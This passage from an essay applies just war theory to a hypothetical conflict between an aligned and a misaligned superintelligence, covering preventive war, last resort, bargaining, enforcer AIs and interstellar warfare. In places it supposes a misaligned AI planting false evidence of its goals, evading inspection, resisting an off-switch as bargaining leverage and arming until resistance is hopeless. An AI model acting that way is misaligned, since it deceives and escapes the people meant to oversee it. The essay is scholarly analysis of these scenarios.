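McMahan begins with defence by individuals. He points out that all defence is preventive, since nobody can defend against a harm that has already happened. An attack in progress matters because it is good evidence of harm to come, but other evidence can be just as good.

In McMahan's Paralysis Case, you have an illness that will leave you completely paralysed in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you are helpless. You overhear him discussing the plan and find the details in his diary, but he persuades the police that you are delusional. Only one hospital can keep you alive, so you cannot flee. McMahan thinks you may kill him now if that is the only way to survive. The attack is a week away, but a 90 per cent chance of murder next week is worse than a 30 per cent chance of murder by a clumsy attacker today.

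Even with good evidence of a future attack, it is harder to explain how people who have not yet done anything wrong can be liable to attack. McMahan imagines a five-year-old with a rare combination of genes that gives him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. It might be permissible to confine the boy for life, but this would be like quarantine, not punishment. It would wrong him, and everyone else would owe him as normal and happy a life as they could provide.

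A misaligned superintelligence that had so far harmed nobody would be in much the same position as the boy, because its training gave it dangerous goals as his genes gave him dangerous tendencies. If it has moral standing, the only way to justify destroying it for its goals alone would be as the lesser evil. McMahan accepts that killing the boy might be proportionate if confinement could not stop him, and confining a superintelligence might well be impossible.

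McMahan also identifies three ways in which someone can become liable before attacking.

- Committing a wrong that contributes to the later attack. A violent husband holds his wife captive for the two days before he leaves for military service overseas. Two days of captivity would not justify killing him, but captivity together with a serious danger to her life might. If he were also cheating on his taxes, that would not count, because it has nothing to do with the danger. Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran may have been a wrong of the relevant kind.
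- Beginning to carry out a plan. The enemy with the diary has done so, and McMahan puts Osirak in the same category.
- Forming a firm intention. In a variant of the Paralysis Case, the enemy has made no plans but has decided to kill you and lets you know. McMahan thinks this is enough in principle, although he admits that his view is unorthodox.

He doubts that intention alone could justify much in practice, because nobody has an "intentionometer" that reads other minds. States are even harder to read than individuals, since many officials with different aims influence what a state does. Intentions might be easier to read in a war between AIs. If a single AI directed its whole side, an opponent would have only one mind to understand, and might be able to study its goals directly by obtaining a copy of its code. But a superintelligence could also plant false evidence of its goals. Its refusal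 of an inspection would prove little, because an inspection could show an enemy where to strike.

McMahan's other practical objection is that a preventive war usually begins by killing soldiers who know nothing of their leaders' plans, some of whom would have left the army before any attack took place. Conscripts bear very little responsibility, and some of the dead would bear none. If a misaligned AI's forces were machines without moral standing, this objection would disappear, and preventive war would be easier to justify than it is between states. The objection would still apply if the machines were conscious or if people worked for the AI.

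McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but that the burden of justification is almost impossible to meet. Dipert (2006) similarly argues that a few preventive wars could be moral but that the difficulty is knowing which ones.

If knowledge is the difficulty, one remedy is to have someone check the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, would require a state that wants a preventive war to present its evidence to the UN Security Council and to agree in advance that an impartial body will review the war afterwards. The state would face sanctions if the review found the war unjustified, and the states that had opposed the war would face them if the review found it was needed. A state that the Council blocked could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own accountability procedures. Because strong states might refuse to pay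 any penalty, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that these states could place assets in escrow beforehand.

Both recognise that checking whether a threat is real takes time. By 1939, Britain and France had better grounds for regarding Germany as a threat than they had in 1936, but Germany had also become harder to stop.

It would be hard to arrange a review after the event between superintelligences, since the winner might control everything and the loser might no longer exist. Escrow seems more promising. An aligned AI could place some of its territory with a neutral enforcer, like Consensus-1 in the Elara-3 story, and forfeit it if its evidence turned out to be false. This would work only if the enforcer could survive the war and keep control of the territory.

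### Imminence between the stars

Webster's test assumes that an attack has a visible beginning. Armies mobilise and ships leave port, and news of this arrives well before they do. In space, a weapon might travel almost as fast as the light that carries news of its launch.

If a rival is D light years away and its weapon travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, its target has D × (1/v − 1) years between seeing the launch and being hit. From ten light years away, a weapon at half the speed of light gives ten years' warning. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, it gives about five weeks. A beam of light gives none. For anything slower than light, the warning grows with distance, so even the 99 per cent weapon gives about 25,000 years if it is launched from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. The imminence requirement therefore leaves the target with no warning only against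 weapons that travel at the speed of light or are already hidden nearby. This calculation does not show whether such weapons could do serious damage.

The delay also affects the side that strikes first. It sees a rival ten light years away as the rival was ten years ago, and even a light-speed strike takes another ten years to arrive. The decision therefore depends on a forecast that runs 20 years beyond the latest evidence. If the attacker sends a fleet at half the speed of light, the forecast must cover 30 years. By the time the fleet arrives, the rival might have dismantled its weapons or built a thousand times more.

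A different problem arises if whichever side is ahead after the first century of expansion will stay ahead forever. The last chance to defend against a hostile leader would then come long before it attacked anyone, as in the Paralysis Case.

But a side can face a closing window whether or not it is in the right. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War: Concept and Propositions*, defines preventive war as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. Dale Copeland, writing alongside Levy, explains Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 this way. Japan, the aggressor, expected to decline as trade restrictions cut it off from resources, and it preferred to fight while it still could. In the Elara-3 story, the misaligned AIs see their chances falling, and they have the stronger reason to fight soon. Political scientists regard such shifts as a commitment problem,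 which matters for whether war is ever a last resort.

### Rivals that outgrow good values

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, Carlsmith describes a rival that might be harmless now and unbeatable later. He begins with the strategy-stealing assumption, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their competitors. For example, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they made with them.

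Carlsmith doubts that this is always true. He imagines "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy could not copy them without destroying it. A paperclip maximiser would sign a treaty against such waste because it needs the material for paperclips, but the locusts would refuse because they want to burn galaxies. Good agents might also be slower because they stop to reflect, refuse to lie or have fragile humans to protect.

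Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal, at least with locust-like agents. Society might ban their creation, or limit their expansion and weapons. He finds this frightening and compares it to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A power strong enough to suppress every dangerous competitor could become a tyranny or stop all growth and learning. There might also be no clear moment to act. When an audience member suggests that real cases will be "half-locusts", Carlsmith replies that the same competitive pressure would still push them towards the extreme.

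Carlsmith's argument offers only limited support for war, which he does not propose. A young locust-like AI that intends to consume inhabited systems might be liable to attack on McMahan's view about intentions. If it intends only to outrun everyone to empty galaxies, it threatens nobody's home, and Luban's exception would not cover it. A commenter on the talk thinks it about 80 per cent likely that defence beats attack in space. On that view, leaving locusts unchecked loses only about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. A preventive war that destroyed more than that would then be worse than doing nothing, even if victory was certain.

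### When each side expects the other to strike

Suppose an aligned AI and a misaligned one control neighbouring star systems and both prefer peace to war. The invented numbers below show how each AI scores the possible outcomes for itself.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This AI waits | 100 | 20 |
| This AI strikes | 80 | 50 |

Let p be the probability that the rival strikes. Waiting is worth 100 − 80p on average and striking is worth 80 − 30p, so striking is better when p is above 40 per cent.

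The aligned AI thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is bent on war, which is too low to make striking first worthwhile. But it realises that a rival with no desire for war might still strike out of fear, and it puts the chance of this at 20 per cent. Twenty per cent of the remaining 70 is 14, so the total chance of an attack rises to 44 per cent, which is high enough that the aligned AI does better by striking first.

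The misaligned AI can reason the same way, since it knows that humans have often discussed destroying AIs like it. Both strike, and each ends up with 50 when it could have had 100. Neither has misjudged the other, because each was about to attack. Greater intelligence might make things worse. If each can reconstruct the other's reasoning, it will raise its estimate of the chance of attack from 44 per cent to near certainty.

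Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis. They add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger.

The example also gives a rough idea of what Luban's rule could achieve. If a shared expectation that nobody strikes first cut the chance of an attack out of fear from one in five to one in ten, the total would fall to 37 per cent, and both sides would wait. This would work even if the misaligned AI did not care about morality, as long as it believed that its rival followed the rule.

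Making it less disastrous to be hit first would help even more. Suppose each side hid enough forces to survive a surprise attack, raising the score for waiting and being struck from 20 to 45. Striking would then be better only if p was above 80 per cent. An aligned AI that feared a first strike should therefore build such a reserve before it considered attacking. It would also help if the rival believed that the aligned AI hated bloodshed, because the rival would then see no need to pre-empt an attack.

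The two sides might not be morally equal. If the misaligned AI was preparing a massacre, its fear of being stopped would not give it a right to strike first. But suppose it had harmed nobody, and the aligned AI had a policy of destroying any rival with bad goals before it grew strong. The aligned AI would then be making an unjust threat, and if its rival had moral standing, the rival might have a just cause for war.

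### What could replace imminence?

McMahan's cases suggest that for someone deciding alone, imminence matters mostly as evidence of necessity. An imminent attack is good evidence that the danger is real and that there is no time for anything but force. When other evidence establishes both, as in the Paralysis Case, how soon the attack will come makes no further difference to whether force is justified.

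Requiring imminence also gives two rivals a public test of when force is allowed. Luban, interpreting Walzer, describes an imminent attack as an unmistakable signal that the enemy has crossed from diplomacy to force. Until then, each side knows what it can do without being attacked. If both sides dropped the requirement and relied on private judgements of necessity, neither could do anything to make itself safe, and both might feel entitled to attack at once.

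The best replacement is probably a rule about actions. An aligned AI could strike first only if its rival had already done something wrong that formed part of an attack, waiting would remove its last effective defence, and interception, fortification or inspection would not be enough. This rule combines Walzer's criterion of active preparation with McMahan's requirement of liability. A settlement could list the forbidden actions in advance, such as building long-range weapons or hiding probes in the other side's territory.

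Under such a rule, the aligned AI could destroy a half-finished weapon decades before anyone fired it, but could not attack a rival merely for having bad goals or growing quickly. The rule has a serious drawback, because a patient AI could obey it until nobody could stop that AI. If overwhelming evidence showed that such an AI would then kill everyone, a strike might still be justified as the lesser evil, as confining the boy might be.

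### Force against AI projects today

The closest current debate is about states and the AI projects they host rather than warring superintelligences. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence. Its enforcement measures include sanctions, visa bans and what the draft calls protective actions: "Disrupt ASI development if needed". The people behind a forbidden project might intend no harm, so the case for stopping them by force would rest on the risk they were imposing on others. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider preventive war from the target's side. If other countries feared that powerful AI would let the United States threaten their survival, they might attack it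 first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use AI this way. Promises would be hard to believe, because a country's behaviour today is a poor guide to what it would do with far more power, and because leaders and their aims change. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival later. They concede that these measures would probably not be enough if rivals were convinced that the United States would soon have such power and wanted to use it against them.

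## When would war be the last resort?

An aligned superintelligence would not have to try everything else before it fought, because the last-resort criterion requires comparing war with the other options. Lazar points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that war would rarely be a last resort in the literal sense, because some alternative nearly always has at least a small chance of working.

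War is not a last resort if diplomacy would do less harm and is at least as likely to remove the threat. The decision is harder when diplomacy would do less harm but is less likely to work. Leaders must then decide how much extra risk they ought to accept to spare the war's victims.

### Weighing war against the alternatives

Lazar develops this account in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). He imagines a man who has two ways to stop an attacker from killing him. Shooting her dead has a 90 per cent chance of working. Disarming her would only break a rib, but it has a 50 per cent chance of working.

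Lazar thinks the man should compare each pair of options and ask whether the extra chance of survival justifies the extra harm. Lazar rejects the rule of doing the least harm that might work, which would require the man to disarm her even if that had only a 10 per cent chance of working. He also rejects the rule that the man may always choose the option with the best odds, which would permit killing her even if disarming her had an 85 per cent chance of working.

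Suppose a misaligned AI is trying to kill eight billion people. A full-scale war has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it but would kill a billion bystanders elsewhere. A blockade has a 70 per cent chance and would kill 10 million. On average, the war would save 1.6 billion more people than the blockade and kill 990 million more, so it would be necessary if every death counted equally. But Lazar gives extra weight to harm to bystanders. If each of their deaths counted double, the extra deaths would count as 1.98 billion, and the war would be unnecessary. It might still be proportionate, since it would save 7.2 billion people on average.

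Lazar judges defenders by the evidence they have. A man who shoots his attacker has not broken the last-resort rule if he could not have known that a hidden button would have raised a barrier between them. A superintelligence would probably know about more of the alternatives to war than a human would, so it could justify fewer wars.

An AI that could resolve most of the doubts people face in war would also have a weaker claim to a lenient test of last resort. Lazar points out that people at war usually know much less than someone fighting off an attacker. The threat may not be real, the people they kill may not be liable to be killed, and any one death may do little to bring victory. These doubts make the test stricter, and in an extreme case it could require surrender. Lazar thinks this would rule out too many wars, so he favours a more permissive standard for war than for self-defence.

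Allies add options too. In another of Lazar's cases, three people each face a killer. Each can survive alone only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers. Lazar argues that people acting as a group, as an army does, ought to choose the joint plan. Aligned AIs in neighbouring star systems might have the same duty, unless the attack would arrive before they could exchange messages.

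### Deals that are better than war for both sides

The main alternative to war over cosmic resources is a settlement. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that two rational sides should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over.

Let p be the aligned side's chance of winning and d the fraction of all resources that the war would destroy. The winner takes the remaining 1 − d.

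- By fighting, the aligned side can expect p(1 − d) on average, so it should accept any larger share.
- Its rival can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so it should agree to leave the aligned side anything up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The gap between those two limits is exactly d. The more a war would destroy, the more room there is for a deal.

| Aligned side's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | Shares that both sides prefer to war |
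|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 48% to 68% |
| 60% | 1% | 59.4% to 60.4% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% to 92% |

The 25 per cent that Elara-3 accepts is below all of these ranges. In the simple model, each side cares only about its average share, but Elara-3 also dislikes risk and bloodshed. Suppose it thinks four times as many galaxies are only twice as good. With a 60 per cent chance of winning and a fifth of everything destroyed, a guaranteed 29 per cent would then be as good as war. If it also cares about the people who would die, 25 per cent could be enough.

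If an aligned AI went to war after turning down a lasting deal that protected people and fell inside the range, it would cause enormous destruction and expect to end up with fewer resources than the deal offered. That would clearly fail Lazar's test. A deal below the range is harder to judge, because the AI could then expect a larger share from war.

One objection is that such deals reward threats. A misaligned AI's share depends on how well it would do in a war, so it can get more by building weapons. The aligned AI should count this incentive against settling, but the harm from it would have to be very large to justify a war that destroyed a fifth of the universe.

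### What can block a deal

In Lazar's account, we judge necessity by comparing only the available options. A settlement that the rival would break next year is not available, however good its terms. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's model to ask whether humans and AIs of roughly human-level power could reach lasting deals. He thinks this would be unusually hard.

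Private information can prevent a settlement. Suppose the aligned side puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, while its rival puts its own at 60 per cent. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the aligned side will accept no less than 56 per cent of the resources, and its rival no less than 48 per cent. That adds up to 104 per cent, so no deal can satisfy both. Simply sharing their estimates would not solve this, because each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

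If a war would be very destructive, the two sides could be more overconfident and still have a deal they would both accept. If it would destroy half of everything, such a deal would exist no matter how overconfident they were.

Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree a lot about who would win. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into odds of victory, and there has been no war between humans and AIs to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to a computer. People who think of AIs as docile tools may put their chance of victory at 100 per cent and not see that there is someone to bargain with.

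**Shifts of power.** Even if the two sides agree about the odds today, they may expect those odds to change. Suppose 100 galaxies are at stake. Ten will be used up in the first century, and the other 90 will become available afterwards. The aligned side has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now but only a 20 per cent chance later. A war at either time would destroy a fifth of the galaxies still at stake.

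Fighting now is worth 48 galaxies to the aligned side on average. If it makes peace instead, it would get at most about 42, because its rival could give it all ten of the early galaxies but would later fight rather than concede more than 36 per cent of the other 90. A permanent split of 50 each would be better than war for both sides, but the aligned side knows that its rival would want to break the agreement after growing stronger.

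This is a commitment problem, and Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts of power make it dangerous. Goldstein expects such shifts with AI because more data and computing power make AI systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs. Drawing on Jack Levy's work, he adds that a fast shift leaves the declining side less time to arm itself, find allies or reach an accommodation. That side therefore has fewer alternatives to war, although the limits on preventive war still apply.

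Sometimes the deal itself would shift the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch. An AI that agrees to have one becomes less able to insist on the rest of the deal. Giving the AI a limited right to improve itself creates the opposite problem, because it would make the AI stronger in the next round of talks.

**Indivisible stakes.** Two sides may want something that they cannot divide. Fearon thought this could prevent a deal, but Powell disagrees. If the aligned side had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, for example, a lottery could give it the same chance of getting the whole prize without destroying anything. The loser might not accept the result, however, which is another commitment problem. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list shared control and side-payments as other solutions.

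With 20 billion galaxies to share, most of the prize is easy to divide, but safety from vacuum decay is hard to divide. If one side keeps the right to run experiments that could destroy everything, the other has no protection. The two sides might still reach a deal in which the misaligned AI gives up the experiments in return for more galaxies.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also discusses how wars escalate, which matters for last resort because a limited war is one alternative to an unlimited one. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight with restraint and 0.1 if both fight without it. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its enemy is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too.

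Human enemies often settle on limits to a war without discussing them. They rely on what Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are lines that each side expects the other to notice, such as a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein worries that AIs would have no equivalent of civilians or cities, so humans would have nothing to spare in exchange for the safety of theirs. He suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a particular computing cluster.

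Clear boundaries might be easier to draw in space than on Earth. Schelling thought islands made good boundaries because nobody can cross the water by accident. Galaxies are separated even more clearly, and an AI that held some of them would have territory to lose.

### Could superintelligences solve these problems?

Goldstein deliberately leaves out AIs far stronger than humans. A side that can win with almost no losses has little reason to bargain. Commenters on his online summary, also called *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, question other parts of his argument. One doubts that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. Another thinks a dangerous AI might be more like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with.

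These objections are weaker for two superintelligences of similar strength. Neither could win without heavy losses, each might direct its whole side, and both would be able to negotiate, though they may not be willing to.

The two AIs should also find it easier to agree on their odds of winning. If each was afraid to reveal its weapons, they could jointly build a third AI to inspect both sides in secret, report only who would probably win, and then erase itself. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not corrupted the third AI or hidden a fleet from it. Results from a distant star system would also be years out of date when they arrived.

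Commitment would probably remain the hardest problem. Even a perfect inspection shows only what a rival is like now. The rival might later rewrite its goals, or find a new weapon that makes the agreement worthless to it. If both sides could build an enforcer like Elara-3's Consensus-1, neither would need to trust the other's future intentions. But the enforcer would have to be stronger than either side wherever they might cheat, and they would have to transfer power to it without giving anyone a chance to strike. They might do this in small matching steps, so that neither was ever much weaker than the other.

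A single enforcer on Earth could not uphold a settlement across the whole universe. Forethought imagines an aggressor that conquers an inhabited galaxy. Its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the fighting to others. A threat of punishment would therefore do little to make a settlement credible.

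### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought proposed instead that every probe leaving the solar system be required to carry an enforcer, a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from Robert Nozick's term for a minimal state that only protects people and their property. Forethought takes the idea from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone else in the colony its probe founded. It would watch the construction of large industrial facilities and new AIs so that nobody could build something that could overpower it. It would let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of it and obeyed any rules against wasteful racing. It would also stop people from seizing others' property, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe. The colony could govern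 itself in all other matters.

People in different galaxies could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between them. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, who each promise to run certain digital minds for the other. Without a local enforcer, Earl might keep his promise for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated.

A settlement between an aligned and a misaligned AI has the same weakness, and nightwatchmen could remove much of it. Each side would know that the other's colonies could not prepare an invasion, however much the colonies' goals changed. If both sides accepted the system and it worked, it is hard to see how war could be a last resort. But they would have to agree before either had sent out unsupervised probes. The misaligned AI would also have good reason to suspect a nightwatchman designed by its rival, and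 imposing one on it by force would itself be an act of war.

Forethought itself raises several doubts. A bad set of rules might last for an extremely long time, but rules that were too easy to change would give rogue colonies a way around them. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one bug could endanger every colony. Using several designs would make a universal failure less likely but raise the chance that at least one was flawed. With ten independent designs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, that chance is nearly 10 per cent. One flawed design might be enough to let a colony trigger vacuum decay.

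The surveillance might also be extensive, and some people would consider it incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, and would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen could enforce only a narrow set of rules.

It suggests that the nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, cosmic expansion will have cut each group of galaxies off from all the others, so none could ever attack another. Most future lives might come after that point, and those people could live without nightwatchmen. But then there would be nobody to stop a colony from creating suffering.

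### The price of waiting

Inspectors, enforcers and treaties all take time. Someone might therefore argue that war becomes the last resort because humanity cannot wait through long negotiations while galaxies become unreachable.

On Ord's figures, a thousand years of talks would put about 3,000 galaxies out of reach, or roughly one part in five million of everything now reachable. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, the talks would be worth that loss even if they improved the chance of avoiding war by only one in a million. The delay would have to last about a billion years to lose as much as the war would destroy. The two sides could also reduce the loss by settling undisputed galaxies while they argued about the rest.

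Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, makes delay sound much worse. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the region that includes our galaxy, and supposes that each of its 10 trillion stars could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. With digital minds, the loss could be 100,000 trillion trillion potential lives a second.

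Yet Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise total wellbeing should put safety well ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of millions of years wastes only a small part of what they could provide, while a catastrophe could waste all of it. By his estimate, reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

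He reaches a different conclusion for people who care only about those who already exist or will exist anyway. They should worry that people alive today will die of old age before they can benefit from space, so they have to balance speed against safety. An aligned superintelligence might ease this trade-off by curing ageing before the talks began.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that nobody is suffering during the talks. If the misaligned AI were already killing people or running minds in agony, a thousand years of talks would be a moral disaster, even if waiting meant losing very few galaxies.

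Delay could also hurt the aligned side if its rival is growing faster. Suppose again that a war would destroy a fifth of everything. Each percentage point that the aligned side loses from its chance of winning then reduces what it can expect from a war by 0.8 per cent of all resources, or 160 million galaxies, which is as much as cosmic expansion would take in about 40 million years. If the rival gained one percentage point during ten years of talks, that would damage humanity's bargaining position far more than cosmic expansion would over the same period.

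The danger is probably greatest early on. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that one country or company could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined by acquiring resources within the solar system. An AI might do the same during negotiations over distant galaxies.

The aligned AI should therefore ask first for a freeze on weapons and growth that binds both sides equally, with inspectors to check it. If the rival accepts and the inspections work, little would be lost by letting the talks continue for centuries. If it refuses and keeps arming, that would be stronger evidence for war than the failure of any one round of talks. Even then, the rival might only be afraid of what the inspectors would reveal, and the aligned AI would still have to compare war with strengthening its own defences.

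## What chance of success would such a war have?

Lang takes a reasonable chance of success to mean one that is not very low. An aligned superintelligence could have a just cause for war and no acceptable alternative, but still be very likely to lose. The success criterion would then count against fighting.

Like Lazar, Thomas Hurka argues in *Proportionality and Necessity* that proportionality already covers this criterion, because a hopeless war does great harm for a small expected benefit.

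Suppose a war would kill a billion bystanders whether it succeeded or failed, and would save eight billion people if it succeeded. If every death counts equally, the war needs better than a one-in-eight chance of success to be proportionate. If each bystander's death counts double, it needs better than one in four. If deaths count equally but the war would kill only 10 million bystanders, a chance slightly better than one in 800 could be enough.

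On this view, there is no minimum chance of success that every war must have. That seems right for these cases, but very large stakes are again a problem, because anyone who counts trillions of possible future lives as a benefit could justify a war with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Asking about success separately is also useful in practice, because leaders who have to state their odds will find it harder to use a good cause to hide that a war is hopeless.

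### Fighting without hope

Hurka's reasoning has an awkward implication for people who are almost certain to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wayne, whose shelter is surrounded by a gang that wants to kill him. He has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them, but he will almost certainly die anyway. If harm that achieves nothing is wrong, Wayne should put down his gun and let them kill him.

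The philosopher Daniel Statman thinks that any theory with this implication must be mistaken. He argues that shooting back does achieve something, because Wayne can still defend his honour. Other philosophers justify hopeless resistance as a protest against the wrong, or as giving the attackers what they deserve. *Honorable Survivors*, a reply to Statman, reports Joseph Bowen's objection that appeals to honour would permit too much defensive harm.

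Whatever Wayne is permitted to do to the gang, his honour is a poor reason to kill a bystander, and wars nearly always kill bystanders. Helen Frowe argues that an individual should not put bystanders in serious danger for a defence that will probably fail, and that the same is true of a state.

Uniacke (2014) argues in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* that a war needs a reasonable chance of success, but personal self-defence can be justified without one. She attributes the difference to the political authority and responsibility of whoever decides on war. Jensen, in a review of *How We Fight*, the book that contains her chapter, takes her to mean that a person may resist with no hope at all. But in a passage that Husak (2018) quotes in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, she says that people can justify force as self-defence only if they believe it can fend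 off the attack "to some extent". On that view, Wayne would need a different justification, perhaps Statman's.

Lang treats war differently because governments order soldiers to fight and because civilians die too. He also considers the objection that the success criterion favors bullies, since the stronger an aggressor becomes, the harder it is to justify resisting. He doubts that this makes the criterion senseless, because a government should not sacrifice its soldiers' lives for nothing.

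An aligned superintelligence would be more like a government than like Wayne, because it would be risking the lives of billions of other people. If its forces were machines without moral standing, the war would waste no soldiers' lives, but it could still kill civilians. Civilians would have little to lose from a desperate defence if the rival meant to exterminate them. But if the rival wanted only distant galaxies, they would survive if the superintelligence didn't fight, and could lose everything if it did.

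The objection about bullies is more serious here than Lang's reply suggests. A misaligned AI that knew its opponent would never fight a hopeless war would have a reason to arm until resistance was hopeless. The aligned AI could reduce that incentive by building strong defences early, if they don't take too many resources.

### Success without victory

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most analysts expected a quick Russian victory. Neilsen (2023), in *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?*, points out that Ukraine would then have failed the usual test of success. Much of what later improved its chances, including public morale and foreign weapons, became clear only after the fighting began.

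Neilsen suggests that a country may succeed without winning. It might force a stalemate, keep most of its independence, weaken the aggressor or deter other aggressors. She recognises that governments could stretch this idea until any outcome counted as success. She also considers dropping the criterion, partly because a population that wants to fight against the odds may have a right to do so.

An aligned AI might fight to conquer its rival, to contain it, or to stop something it was doing, such as tormenting digital minds. The chance of success could be very different for each aim, so a sensible safeguard would be for the AI to state its aim before it fought.

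### A war between two galaxies

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an analysis of war between two civilisations, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Rob Wiblin presented it in a 2026 video for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In the scenario, the civilisations are about equally strong. Each can use all the energy of its galaxy and has nothing useful left to invent, and neither can break the known laws of physics. Millidge concludes that the defender has a large advantage, which is called defence dominance.

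The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser, which would strike without warning. The attacker could surround its stars with Dyson spheres, vast arrays of solar collectors, and focus the power of many stars on a target a few hundred kilometres wide. Millidge puts the power at about 10^35 watts, roughly 260 million times the Sun's output. Wiblin's figures imply that such a beam would tear Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, not the few microseconds he mentions.

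Aiming is much harder. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets are predictable enough to hit after five million years, but anything that moves at random is not. If a space habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, it could be about 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it when the beam arrives, or a thousand times Earth's distance from the Sun. Widening the beam to cover everywhere the habitat might be would make it too weak to do much damage.

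Millidge imagines swarms of objects, from specks of dust to asteroids, that travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light or faster and destroy things by hitting them. They could carry sensors, survey the defender's galaxy as they approached, and steer towards moving habitats.

But the defender would have time to respond to projectiles. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, they would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch (Millidge's rougher figure is 250,000). Even if the defender didn't notice them until they were inside its galaxy, it might have decades or centuries to react.

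They also take much less energy to deflect than to launch. Accelerating one kilogram to that speed takes as much energy as fusing about 180 kilograms of hydrogen, even if none of the energy is wasted. A sideways push of one metre per second, a light year from the target, would make the projectile miss by about 35,000 kilometres, almost three times the width of Earth. The projectile could steer back, so the defender would also use lasers to blind its sensors and damage its engines. These lasers would be firing at a nearby target, unlike the attacker's.

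To conquer the galaxy, the attacker would eventually have to send ships that could stop there. Carrying fuel for braking would increase the energy needed to accelerate them, and the braking exhaust would point towards the defender and be visible for thousands of years. Ships that slowed down by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas around the galaxy would also be detectable, because the drag would produce radiation. On arrival, the attacker's ships would face an enemy with a galaxy's worth of industry, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

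Millidge expects a capable attacker to combine these weapons. It would launch projectiles long before firing its lasers, so that both arrived at the same time. The lasers would destroy fixed defences while the projectiles sought out mobile targets. After millions of years of bombardment, small self-replicating probes might get through gaps in the defences and build weapons from the wreckage.

A well-prepared defender could survive all this by having no centre to destroy. Millidge compares attacking such a civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog". The defender would take hydrogen out of its stars and use it to fuel billions of habitats on randomly changing orbits. It would scatter its sensors and lasers widely, keep spare factories cold and dark to make them hard to see, and hide enough weapons to strike back.

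The attacker would therefore probably use more resources in the war than it would gain from the conquered galaxy. Wiblin points out that even a paperclip maximiser would end up with more paperclips if it stayed home and defended what it had. If that is right, people in well-defended galaxies have less to fear from a misaligned AI that only wants resources, and less need to fight it.

The main exception is an attacker that wants to harm its rival for reasons other than gain. Millidge mostly has spite or ideology in mind, but an aligned superintelligence that went to war to stop suffering in another galaxy would also be this kind of attacker, and it might accept enormous losses without gaining any territory. Wiblin suggests that negotiation or trade might change the rival's behaviour with far fewer resources. But paying a rival to stop might encourage it to create more suffering to get paid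 again, so an agreement would also need inspectors.

### Doubts about the defender's advantage

Millidge says he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about particular points. An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections and describes three as major. The biggest concerns the size of the lasers. Every beam spreads as it travels, but a wider array produces a beam that spreads less. Millidge thinks an array thousands of kilometres wide would be enough, but according to the review he is off by ten orders of magnitude.

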